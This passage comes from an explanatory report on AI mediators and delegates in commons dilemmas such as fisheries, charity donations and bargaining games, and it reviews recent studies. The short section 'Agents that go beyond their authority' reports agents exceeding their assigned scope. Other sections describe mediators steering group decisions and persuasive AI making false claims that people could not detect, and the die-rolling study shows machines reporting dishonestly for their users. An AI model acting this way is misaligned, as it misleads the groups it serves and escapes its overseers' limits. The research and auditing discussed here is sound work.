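| A working fishery | dozens to thousands | decades, with people joining and leaving | a household's income |

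If the planner in the pool game set quotas once a year, 40 rounds would take 40 years. Over that time crews would retire, boats would improve, the water might warm and the company running the planner might change hands. The players faced none of these changes. Even without them, the pool ran out early in 35 per cent of the planner's games, a risk of about 1 per cent per round. A fisheries ministry would probably want a lower risk before letting the planner set quotas for a real fish stock.

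Low stakes also give people little reason to look for weaknesses. The pool planner shares almost equally when the pool is nearly full, and it excludes defectors for only one to five rounds. A player could keep a whole allocation of 50, sit out two rounds while the others refill the pool, and then receive 50 again. That player would average 16.7 a round, compared with 14.3 for someone who always keeps the safe 29 per cent. If the exclusion lasted three rounds, the defector would average 12.5 and would do better to cooperate.

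Over 40 rounds, the two-round version of this trick would have earned a player about 76 pence extra, whereas a crew that lives on £60,000 a season would gain £10,000 a year from it. The planner might have become less generous to someone who did this repeatedly, but players had little reason to find out for so little money. The planner's groups earned more with practice over three games, which suggests that casual players don't learn to exploit it quickly. Professional fishers would be a harder test, because they would have years to study the planner and could share what they learned.

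### The first simulated fisheries

Some researchers have replaced the people with language models, which can play many more games under many more conditions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated commons called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. The agents can safely take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each, but if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. A run succeeds if the fishery lasts 12 months. Pasture and river pollution scenarios use the same arithmetic.

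Most of the 15 models tested never sustained the resource, and the smaller ones exhausted it in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

The researchers also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish their habits, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The success rate fell to 33.3 per cent and the catch was shared much less equally, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The lower success rate represents only three runs out of 15, so chance could explain it, but the rise in inequality fits the idea that a selfish newcomer can exploit an established group.

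*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed which models succeeded and which failed. Those models are now old, and researchers have since tested newer ones on harder versions of the game.

### What happens when the resource runs short

Newer models can preserve a commons when there is enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that refilled itself. Each agent also generated some power of its own and was instructed to keep its own supply going. The agents could not communicate. Each game used four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

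All three models preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 per cent, all three drew too much. At 20 per cent, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which left the same agents with less power later.

Selfishness alone does not explain this. The researchers calculated that agents who cared only about their own supply, but gave proper weight to later rounds, would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved as if they cared too little about the future, even though their instructions were to keep their own supply going.

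Letting agents write their own rules did little to help them through a shortage. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim so that agents could propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and be governed by the results. He tested eight models, with 40 runs in each condition. Every agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game, so a group of five needed 35.

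When the lake could supply 50 units a round, 75 per cent of runs with self-government lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of runs without it. The difference, which would have supported Ostrom's followers, was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons he had made. When the lake's yield shrank to 28 units, enough for only four agents, no groups succeeded without laws and 2.5 per cent succeeded with them.

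The agents often proposed to expel a member, which would have brought the group's needs down to what the lake could supply, but they voted down almost all of these proposals. When groups began with a treasury of 100 units, their success rate rose to 27.5 per cent, and in ten of the 11 successful runs they kept all five members by sharing out the reserve. A real community might likewise save for a bad year before it has to decide who should leave.

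Rehm's experiment also exposed a weakness in trial runs. Before each vote, software applied the proposed law to a copy of the current fishery and showed the effects. Some laws would expel a member only in a future crisis, so their trial runs showed nobody leaving. In a controlled comparison, agents approved an expulsion 8 per cent of the time when the trial run showed who would be expelled, but 55 per cent of the time when the same law would take effect later. Most of the gap remained when the agents could read the law's full code, so not knowing what the law did cannot fully explain it.

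Still, a trial run tests only the parts of a rule that apply under current conditions. If the crews try out a planner for five good years, they will learn little about how it divides the catch in a bad one. They would also have to test it on simulated shortages and agree beforehand on what result would be acceptable.

### Delegates that cooperate out of habit

A delegate that cooperates in tests may not be weighing its owner's interests. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a disaster would wipe out everyone's savings with a probability the agents knew.

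Each agent's fair share of the target is 20 units, which leaves it with 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 unless the disaster strikes. Meeting the target therefore leaves agents better off on average only if the probability of disaster is above one half. In the original version of this game, half of the human groups reached the target when the probability was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

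The researchers tested five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. Four of them paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Extreme caution could explain that, but not why four of the five still paid when the risk was zero and there was no disaster to prevent. When the researchers told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk, but Grok 4.20 still gave away 36.7 of its 40 units.

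Such a delegate could contribute on a skipper's behalf to a flood wall on a hill, where none is needed. Clearer instructions help some models, but the skipper would still have to test the delegate both when cooperating is wise and when it is a mistake.

Groups of habitual cooperators can also fail when one member is replaced. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, with almost every copy paying exactly 2 units a round. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually paid nothing in the last round, which left the fund 2 units short of the 120-unit target and put everyone's savings at risk. Groups that tended to overpay could still reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member.

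This suggests building in a safety margin, for example by setting quotas a little below what the stock can sustain. But a margin also encourages free riding. When grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed far more than their share, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half of a fair share.

### Bigger groups, or more of them

None of these simulations had more than six agents sharing a resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached groups of 256 by asking each model for a strategy once and having it turn the strategy into a program. Three models wrote hundreds of strategies for each game, some meant to serve the group and others the individual.

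The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy other users who earned more. In a game about a shared resource, users reached 91 per cent of the highest possible welfare in groups of four, but 15 per cent in groups of 64, where selfish strategies had taken over.

Small groups fare better partly because some of them will contain only cooperators, who do well and attract imitators. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative by chance. In groups of 64 this practically never happens, so selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

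Huynh and colleagues found more cooperation in a larger population, which is compatible with Willis and colleagues finding less of it in larger groups. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups. When Huynh and colleagues' whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed the least. In a population of 30, it favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high. Both results favour small groups within a large population.

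Cooperation "at scale" could therefore mean cooperation in many small groups or in one large one. A thousand crews spread over 100 bays might sustain cooperation that a thousand crews on one fishing ground could not. This gives some support to polycentric governance, though the simulated users could not talk, punish anyone or change the rules.

A mediator might reverse the effect of imitation. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, when the models had no help, letting better-earning models replace the others reduced welfare from 7 to 2 per cent of its level under full cooperation. When the models could delegate to a mediator, the same process raised welfare from about 70 per cent to 100. Showing players their partners' past behaviour achieved only 23 to 32 per cent before any replacement. These games had two or three players, so they don't show whether a mediator would restore cooperation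 in a group of 64.

### Why simulated people may mislead

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in a repeated social dilemma on a network. The artificial players partly reproduced the overall level of human cooperation. But they were often more alike in how often they cooperated than the human players, who varied widely, and they responded to their neighbours by different rules.

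A simulation like this could correctly predict average cooperation under today's rule and still be wrong about what will happen under a new one. If its players are too alike, it may also leave out the unusually greedy or spiteful people who would be hardest for the planner to handle.

The 2026 simulation of 50 players on overlapping pools also had no human participants, but it gives some evidence about how a planner performs when conditions change. The researchers trained their planner on runs of 200 steps, then tested it on new networks for 20,000 steps. They also distilled two simpler rules from the planner and tested them the same way.

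The simpler of the two rules depended only on how rich the people around a pool were, much like the rule that came out of the pool game. It worked well when everyone had the same number of links, but less well when some people had many more than others. The second rule also depended on how well connected each pool was. It mostly rewarded contributions in pools in the middle, and shared more equally in the best-connected pools when their members were rich. This rule kept cooperation high in all four types of network, including the two in which the trained planner's early gains had faded.

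Oin and colleagues give a reason beyond readability to prefer a distilled rule to the neural network it came from. But their first rule shows why even a readable rule needs a new test before people use it in a different kind of commons.

### From the laboratory to a public trial

Only trials with real communities can show how people will respond when the outcome matters to them. Participants at the Cooperative AI Foundation's retreat recommended trying AI tools for deliberation in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia. They also thought people who feel shut out of politics would need to see their contributions make a difference.

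Public consultations are harder for an AI mediator than paid experiments. People can ignore them, organised groups can flood them with comments, and officials can disregard the results. High turnout is therefore weak evidence of success. Evaluators would have to compare the people who took part with everyone the decision affects, and check whether the consultation changed the policy.

Someone independent of the developer should also check the summaries. Suppose 2,000 residents comment on a plan for the harbour and an AI system condenses their views. If an evaluator reads 200 comments chosen at random and finds that the summary covers every one, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that the summary missed fewer than 1.5 per cent of all the comments. But 1.5 per cent of 2,000 is 30 people, who could be every shellfish gatherer in the town. The evaluator should therefore also search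 deliberately for the views of small groups that have a lot to lose.

### Agents that go beyond their authority

A system can also fail by doing things nobody authorised. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded their assigned scope, including during the developers' own tests.

The mediator game depends on each crew being able to keep its decision by not delegating. If the mediator can act even for crews that don't delegate, not delegating no longer protects them, and the payoffs in the table no longer match the choices the crews face. A low error rate would not help, because it measures how well the mediator uses the powers it was given.

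The same problem arises with a delegate. Suppose a skipper tells one to spend up to £5,000 on quota, but gives it access to an account that holds £50,000. The limit is then only an instruction, so she could lose ten times what she meant to risk. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the total above £5,000, the limit holds whatever the delegate does. She would then miss an occasional bargain or have to approve larger bids herself. She can set the cap according to how much she can afford to lose, which she knows much better than how the delegate will behave.

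## Whether an AI mediator is neutral

An AI mediator has no vote, but its wording can change what a group decides. It also spends no money, so a bank can't limit it with a spending cap as it can a skipper's delegate. Steering is a shift in a group's decision that comes from the mediator and not from the members' own views or arguments. A mediator can steer without anyone intending it, and a group that sees only its own discussion is unlikely to notice.

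### Nine charities and $7,200

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In this Google DeepMind study, 879 participants divided real donations in groups of three. In each of three rounds, group members privately split a budget among three of nine charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then split it again. The final splits determined how $7,200 was divided among the charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence.

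In the first study, 68 groups had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini as their mediator, with a different one in each round. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups had one round without a mediator and two with Gemini, which had different instructions in each. One version summarised people's views and was not supposed to suggest figures. The other looked for six problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and stepped in when it found one. Both sets of instructions described the mediator as neutral.

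### What the agreement score leaves out

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members on the same charity) ÷ (average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures)

The score is 75α + 25, or zero if that is negative, so full agreement scores 100. If the members choose 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, the two averages are 133 and 450, so α is about 0.70 and the score is 78.

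The score can understate agreement in groups that favour a nearly equal split. If the members choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, no two figures differ by more than one point, but the score is 0. This is because the members disagree about which charity should get the extra point, and the formula measures disagreement relative to the gaps between charities, which are tiny here.

A bigger problem for judging neutrality is that the score measures how much people agree, regardless of what they agree on. Three people score 100 whether they all agree on 60/20/20 or on 20/20/60, so a mediator could move every group from one split to the other without changing the score.

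In the second study, the score rose by an average of 28.9 points without a mediator, 31.8 with the summarising mediator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. These differences were not statistically significant. A mediator had little room to improve the results, since at least half of the rounds without one ended in full agreement.

Mediators can help more when a group has something to find out. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with one right answer, which members could identify only by pooling what each of them privately knew. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without help, 26 of 46 with an AI system that messaged members privately, and 26 of 46 with one that addressed the whole group. The system never saw the candidates' ratings, so its only information about the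 candidates came from what members typed. It would be hard to limit a mediator's information about charities in the same way, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about women's rights and rainforests.

### The shift in donations

The mediators changed where some of the money went, even though they did not change how much people agreed. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting mediator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than people without a mediator did. Parisi and colleagues report p < 0.001 from Welch's two-sided t-test, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if the mediator made no difference.

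However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had chosen the number of groups to detect changes in agreement. Nine charities and two mediators allow 18 comparisons, and the researchers report no correction for multiple comparisons. The result would remain significant even under a strict correction, which would require p < 0.0028.

The number of independent results matters more. Each group discussed each charity once, so only about 75 groups discussed the women's fund under each condition. Three people who have just agreed on a split provide something closer to one result than three. If the test counted them as three, the true margin of error could be up to 1.7 times as wide as the one calculated, and at that width a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06. The researchers also compared final splits rather than how far people had moved from their starting positions, so chance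 differences in what people wanted beforehand could explain part of the gap.

Even a real shift may not be steering in the strict sense. The problem-spotting mediator kept asking people for their reasons, so they may have thought harder and come to prefer another charity because of their own arguments. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest a less innocent cause: mediators make unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them.

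The experiment had no human mediators because, Parisi and colleagues explain, professionals rarely attend five-minute meetings and would have differed from one another. Without them, we can't tell whether 5.5 points is large compared with a human mediator's effect, since people who summarise a discussion also repeat some proposals and drop others. Participants might also have liked having any mediator, human or not. Bergen and Kraus did compare an AI system with professionals, but their students prepared for a dispute alone and made no joint decision that the system could have influenced.

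### Feeling included

Most participants preferred a round with a mediator, and the more they cared about the outcome, the less likely they were to prefer a round without one (r = −0.32). In explaining their choice, participants mentioned inclusion in nearly 200 answers, for example saying that the mediator made sure everyone was heard.

The transcripts don't show more equal participation with a mediator. The researchers' measure of inequality, the variance in how many messages each member sent, was 2.22 without a mediator, 2.39 with the summarising mediator and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one. Groups with a mediator sent about 14 messages a round, compared with 15 in groups without one. The summarising mediator wrote 186 words a round, more than the three members put together (128).

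Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That phrase may be too strong, because counting messages is a crude way to measure influence. Someone who makes one good point that the mediator brings back into the discussion may be better included than someone who talks a lot and is ignored. However, when participants rated how far they felt heard after each round, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a mediator and 4.4 with either version. People mentioned inclusion when they explained their preference, but did not report more of it when asked directly.

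The paper also concludes that people reported more trust in the conditions where steering occurred. None of the survey questions it lists is about trust, so this conclusion seems to rest on people's preferences and comments. No one measured whether participants checked the mediator's summaries less carefully, either. The underlying warning is still sound, because a satisfaction survey would not have revealed what happened to the women's fund.

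### Where a lean comes from

A mediator can mention every opinion when there are five, but when there are 300 it has to choose which to repeat. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The scores came from an automated judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48), though the next best judge's correlation was about 0.20. Under-representation isn't inevitable, since the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more than proportionate weight.

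A consultation could avoid rewriting by publishing a few participants' opinions in their own words. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies ways to choose these opinions so that each represents about the same number of people. With 700 participants and seven places, each opinion would represent about 100 people. This keeps the model's phrasing out of the result, but 30 shellfish gatherers would still be too few to get a place.

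The same test of 18 models found that the order in which a model read the opinions also affected its summary. In a live discussion, a mediator can set the agenda by going first. In one charity discussion, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone had stated a preference, including one labelled "urgent need", and a member picked that one. Later, a member wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the mediator counted that charity's share as 40. Its final proposal therefore gave the rainforest 21 per cent instead of the correct average of 14, and time ran out before anyone could object.

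Models also have political leanings. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. On average, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, while Grok's did not. How a model leans depends partly on its instructions. When the researchers told GPT to give each side one short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than five points on average.

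Instructions can introduce bias as well as remove it. The two versions of Gemini in the charity experiment ran on the same model, and neither version's instructions mentioned women's charities. An operator who wanted to hurt the fund could do so more reliably, for instance by telling the mediator to always mention it last.

### One mediator in a thousand communities

If every group had counted equally, the shift would have cost the Global Fund for Women about $65 of the $6,281 donated through the second study. The same shift could cost far more if many groups used the same mediator.

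Suppose a government gives £10,000 to each of 1,000 coastal communities to divide among harbour repairs, safety equipment and restocking the fishery. The same AI mediator serves all of them and lowers the share for restocking by 5.5 percentage points. Each community then spends £550 less on restocking, which its members would struggle to notice, but the total across all the communities is £550,000.

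Now suppose each community has its own human mediator, whose bias is typically just as large but may go either way. Some will favour restocking and others harbour repairs, so their biases partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on *r*, the correlation between any two mediators' biases:

typical average bias = 5.5 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ 1,000)

| Correlation between mediators' biases (*r*) | Typical average bias | Money moved in one direction |
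|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent people) | 0.17 points | £17,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 points | £175,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 points | £389,000 |
| 1 (the same AI system everywhere) | 5.5 points | £550,000 |

Human mediators' biases cancel out well only if they are nearly independent. Professionals who trained together and come from similar backgrounds may have correlated biases, and even a correlation of 0.1 raises the total bias tenfold. Nobody has measured this correlation, and doing so would require many human mediators, each handling several groups.

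Using several AI suppliers might not help much either. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models from different companies. Nobody told the models to persuade, but about 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models moved opinion. That doesn't prove the models are alike, and Grok's different lean in the approval study suggests they differ on some issues.

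A shared influence is not always harmful. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Opinions tended to move the same way in both, which suggests that talking to the models partly had the same effect as getting good information. Unlike deliberation, however, talking to a model did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

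A shared bias is at least easier to find and fix. An auditor can test one system and have its supplier correct it everywhere, whereas 1,000 human mediators would each need a separate audit.

### When a machine is told to persuade

Accidental leans are probably much weaker than what an operator could achieve on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems moved people's political views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. People could also donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the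 AI system raised 21.3 pence more.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims.

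These results do not show that an ordinary mediator would manipulate a group. The researchers had told the systems to persuade, and each person heard only one side, from a stranger. When a mediator addresses everyone at once, people who disagree can correct it. The findings apply more closely to a mediator that talks to each member privately, because the other members can't see what it says.

A simple precaution might be to limit how much a mediator writes and how fast. In the first charity study, Gemini wrote 539 words a round and the three members wrote 116. Nobody has tested whether a limit reduces steering.

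In conversations the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a group that votes straight after the discussion does so before the effect has had time to fade, and the restocking money will stay in harbour repairs even if everyone later returns to their original opinion.

### A test an auditor could run

An auditor needs a definition of neutrality before testing for it. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Suppose 50 per cent of each side approve of one summary and 70 per cent of each side approve of another. Both are balanced, but only the second could be neutral in this sense, so a mediator can't pass by giving answers that are equally useless to everyone. Requiring that the mediator change nothing would be too strict, because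 it would fail one that helped people pool what they knew.

Approval alone is not enough, since the charity groups liked a process that may have steered them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators assess the quality of deliberation rather than users' satisfaction. An auditor could combine approval with two other tests.

In the cheapest test, which needs no participants, the auditor writes several hundred short discussions whose reasons would suit any option, such as "this one is the most urgent". The mediator responds to each discussion several times, with the names of the options swapped and the speakers in a different order. Its responses should change only as the swap requires. Suppose two of three members want to give half the money to one option. If the mediator presents that as the emerging agreement 90 per cent of the time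 when the option is harbour repairs, but 70 per cent when it is restocking, the difference cannot come from the members' arguments.

The auditor should run this test with the operator's real instructions and in the mediator's actual role. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) measures models' neutrality separately in three roles (answering questions, judging arguments and taking part in debates) because a model that is impartial in one role may not be impartial in another.

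Swapping names shows whether the mediator's text favors one side, but not whether that bias influences people. To test its influence, the auditor needs a live trial that randomly assigns groups to the AI mediator, one of many human mediators, or no mediator. Members record their preferred split before and after the discussion and rate the fairness of the mediator's summary. The auditor then compares how far whole groups moved on each option, and compares the fairness ratings of people who began on opposite sides.

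The mediator passes only if a trial shows that it shifts each option by less than a limit set in advance. Failing to find a significant shift is not enough, because a small trial will miss most shifts. If the average movement typically varies by 15 points from group to group, ruling out a shift of 5.5 points would take about 130 groups under each condition, and ruling out a shift of two points would take about 960. Trials this large are expensive, but a two-point shift would move £200,000 in the coastal programme.

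If the live trial finds a shift, a lean in the name-swapping test suggests that the mediator steered the group. If that test shows no lean and the groups with human mediators shifted the same way, the members may have learned something from a better discussion. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the operator edits the instructions, because either change could introduce a new lean.

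## How people behave when they deal through a machine

Even a delegate that follows its instructions or an unbiased mediator could weaken cooperation if people treat one another worse when they deal through a machine. A fishing crew may be less willing to limit its catch for a rival's sake if a machine decides how much the rival catches. A skipper may let her delegate do something she would be ashamed to do herself. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

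### Meeting somebody else's delegate

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. In each game, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still kept the earnings. Anyone who was less generous towards ChatGPT therefore left a person with less money.

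| What people did | When their partner decided | When ChatGPT decided for their partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if the partner does too | 76% | 70% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned money after being trusted (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Picked the most popular of five options, when matching the partner paid more | 69% | 60% |
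| Offered a share of 10 that the partner could refuse | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are modest but all in the same direction. Some participants could tailor ChatGPT to their own preferences by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, but other participants treated the tailored version no better than the untailored one. However, each participant in these games made two decisions, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Seeing both questions together may have encouraged people to answer them differently, so the effect could be smaller when people deal only with a machine.

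A generous delegate can also raise the average payoff while leaving the person it plays for worse off. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 5 each, two defectors earned 3 each, and a lone defector earned 8 while the cooperator earned 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. At the rates in the table, two people playing each other would earn 4.37 each on average. With ChatGPT playing for one of them, the average would rise to 4.75, but the opponent would get 6.53 and the person ChatGPT plays for would get 2.96.

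So the delegate raises the total but leaves its owner about a third worse off. Most of that loss comes from always cooperating, which would earn only 3.24 even against people who cooperated 56 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.28 comes from people cooperating less with the machine. A skipper who lost a third of her income would soon switch the delegate off.

### Human players with an AI label

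People might treat a machine differently because it plays differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ruled this out by using only human players. They told the 2,234 participants, all in the United States, that some of their opponents were AI. No player knew how they were labeled to the others.

Groups of three bargained over 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

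In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence a round and players labelled as human earned 87.9 pence, a gap of about 18 per cent. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. The "AI" players joined the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for the "humans", but about 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. They earned less even when all three players agreed. A rule that included every delegate in the agreement would therefore leave most of the gap.

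The label seems to have affected how the money was divided more than the total earned. Players earned an average of 76.8 pence a round in groups where everyone carried the AI label and 80.5 pence in groups where everyone carried the human label.

The researchers told some participants that the AI was acting for a person, and others that it was acting for itself. The gap was 14.8 pence in one case and 16.0 pence in the other, so knowing that a person would bear the loss made little difference, though the data don't rule out a small one. About 31 per cent of the people who joined a group are missing from the results, mostly because they dropped out, and the researchers don't report whether people told one version left more often than those told the other.

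### A group in which the label did not matter

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no such penalty. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one simple program, which they labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by half before the four shared it equally. After each round, players saw only the group's total.

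Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. People in the AI groups gave 0.4 tokens less, with a margin of error of about 3.4. People's contributions depended on what they and the rest of their group had given in the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens, although they had not registered this test in advance. They also treated the three people in each group as independent. If those people's contributions were perfectly correlated, the margin of error would be nearly 6 tokens.

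The designs of the two games help reconcile their results. In the bargaining game, a player could offer the "AI" less and the "human" more. In the common fund, every token paid in returned 0.375 to each of the four players, so anyone who wanted to give the AI less also had to give two people less by the same amount each. Players also could not see what the AI had done, and their contributions followed much the same path whether it gave everything or nothing, so it is not surprising that labelling it an AI made no difference.

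The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect of one machine among three partners. In Dvorak's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by seven percentage points when the only partner was a machine. If people react in proportion to the share of their partners that are machines, one in three would lower contributions by two or three tokens, a drop too small to distinguish from zero with 236 people. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority protected the group, and cite research in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

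A fishery that published only its total catch might therefore prevent crews from being penalized for using machine delegates. But it would also hide who was overfishing, and Ostrom found that members of lasting communities monitor one another's conduct. Publishing each crew's catch, but not whether a person or a machine decided it, would let crews monitor one another without revealing who used a delegate, if they could accept not knowing.

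### Disclosure and exploitation

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported a "transparency–efficiency tradeoff" in disclosing a machine's identity. Godazgar and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people sometimes cooperate less when told that a machine is behind behaviour they would have accepted from a person. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues reported that people are keen to exploit a benevolent AI.

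Later results support the trade-off. When Dvorak and colleagues did not tell people whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, people behaved as they did when they knew they faced a person, even though they expected many others to delegate. Hiding the machine increased delegation only slightly, from 38 to 41 per cent of decisions. A separate panel of 647 people could rarely tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, but did better when they also read the reasons given for each decision.

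The evidence on exploitation is more mixed, because people may defect on a machine out of distrust instead of greed. The stag hunt separates these motives because defecting on a partner who cooperates earns 5 instead of 8, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative machine. Cooperation still fell from 76 to 70 per cent, which points to distrust. But people whom ChatGPT had already entrusted with money risked nothing by returning it, and they still returned less, so they seem to have cared less about being fair.

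A machine's conduct may matter more than its label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had language models communicate and play economic games with people. Models that acted fairly, though not perfectly so, drew about as much cooperation as people draw from each other, whether or not the players knew they were machines. Selfish and altruistic models did not. The result for altruistic models fits what Karpus and colleagues found, and it suggests that delegates that cooperate out of habit may do poorly too. But fair conduct doesn't guarantee fair treatment, since people labelled as AI in the bargaining game still earned less after ten rounds.

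Hiding delegates would be a poor way to prevent conflict among the crews in the bay. If a delegate overfished, the other crews would not know whether to complain about the skipper's choices or her software. Secrecy could also stop working once people learned how common delegates were, and no experiment has followed people long enough to test this. Dvorak and colleagues suggest keeping disclosure and adding measures that earn public trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

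Karpus and colleagues found in 2025 that people's cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries. Most of the participants described here lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so the results may differ elsewhere.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change how the person delegating behaves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private ten times and report the results. The researchers paid one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. An honest player would earn about 35 cents, and a player who always reported a six would earn 60.

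Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The figures come from two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, which gave nearly the same results.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
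| They chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out how to get it and can avoid feeling like a liar. Similarly, a skipper who tells her delegate to maximise her profit doesn't have to ask it to under-report her catch.

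The 15 per cent figure probably overstates the difference between the dial and the examples. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when choosing among the three sets of examples. The researchers also compared the average numbers reported, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

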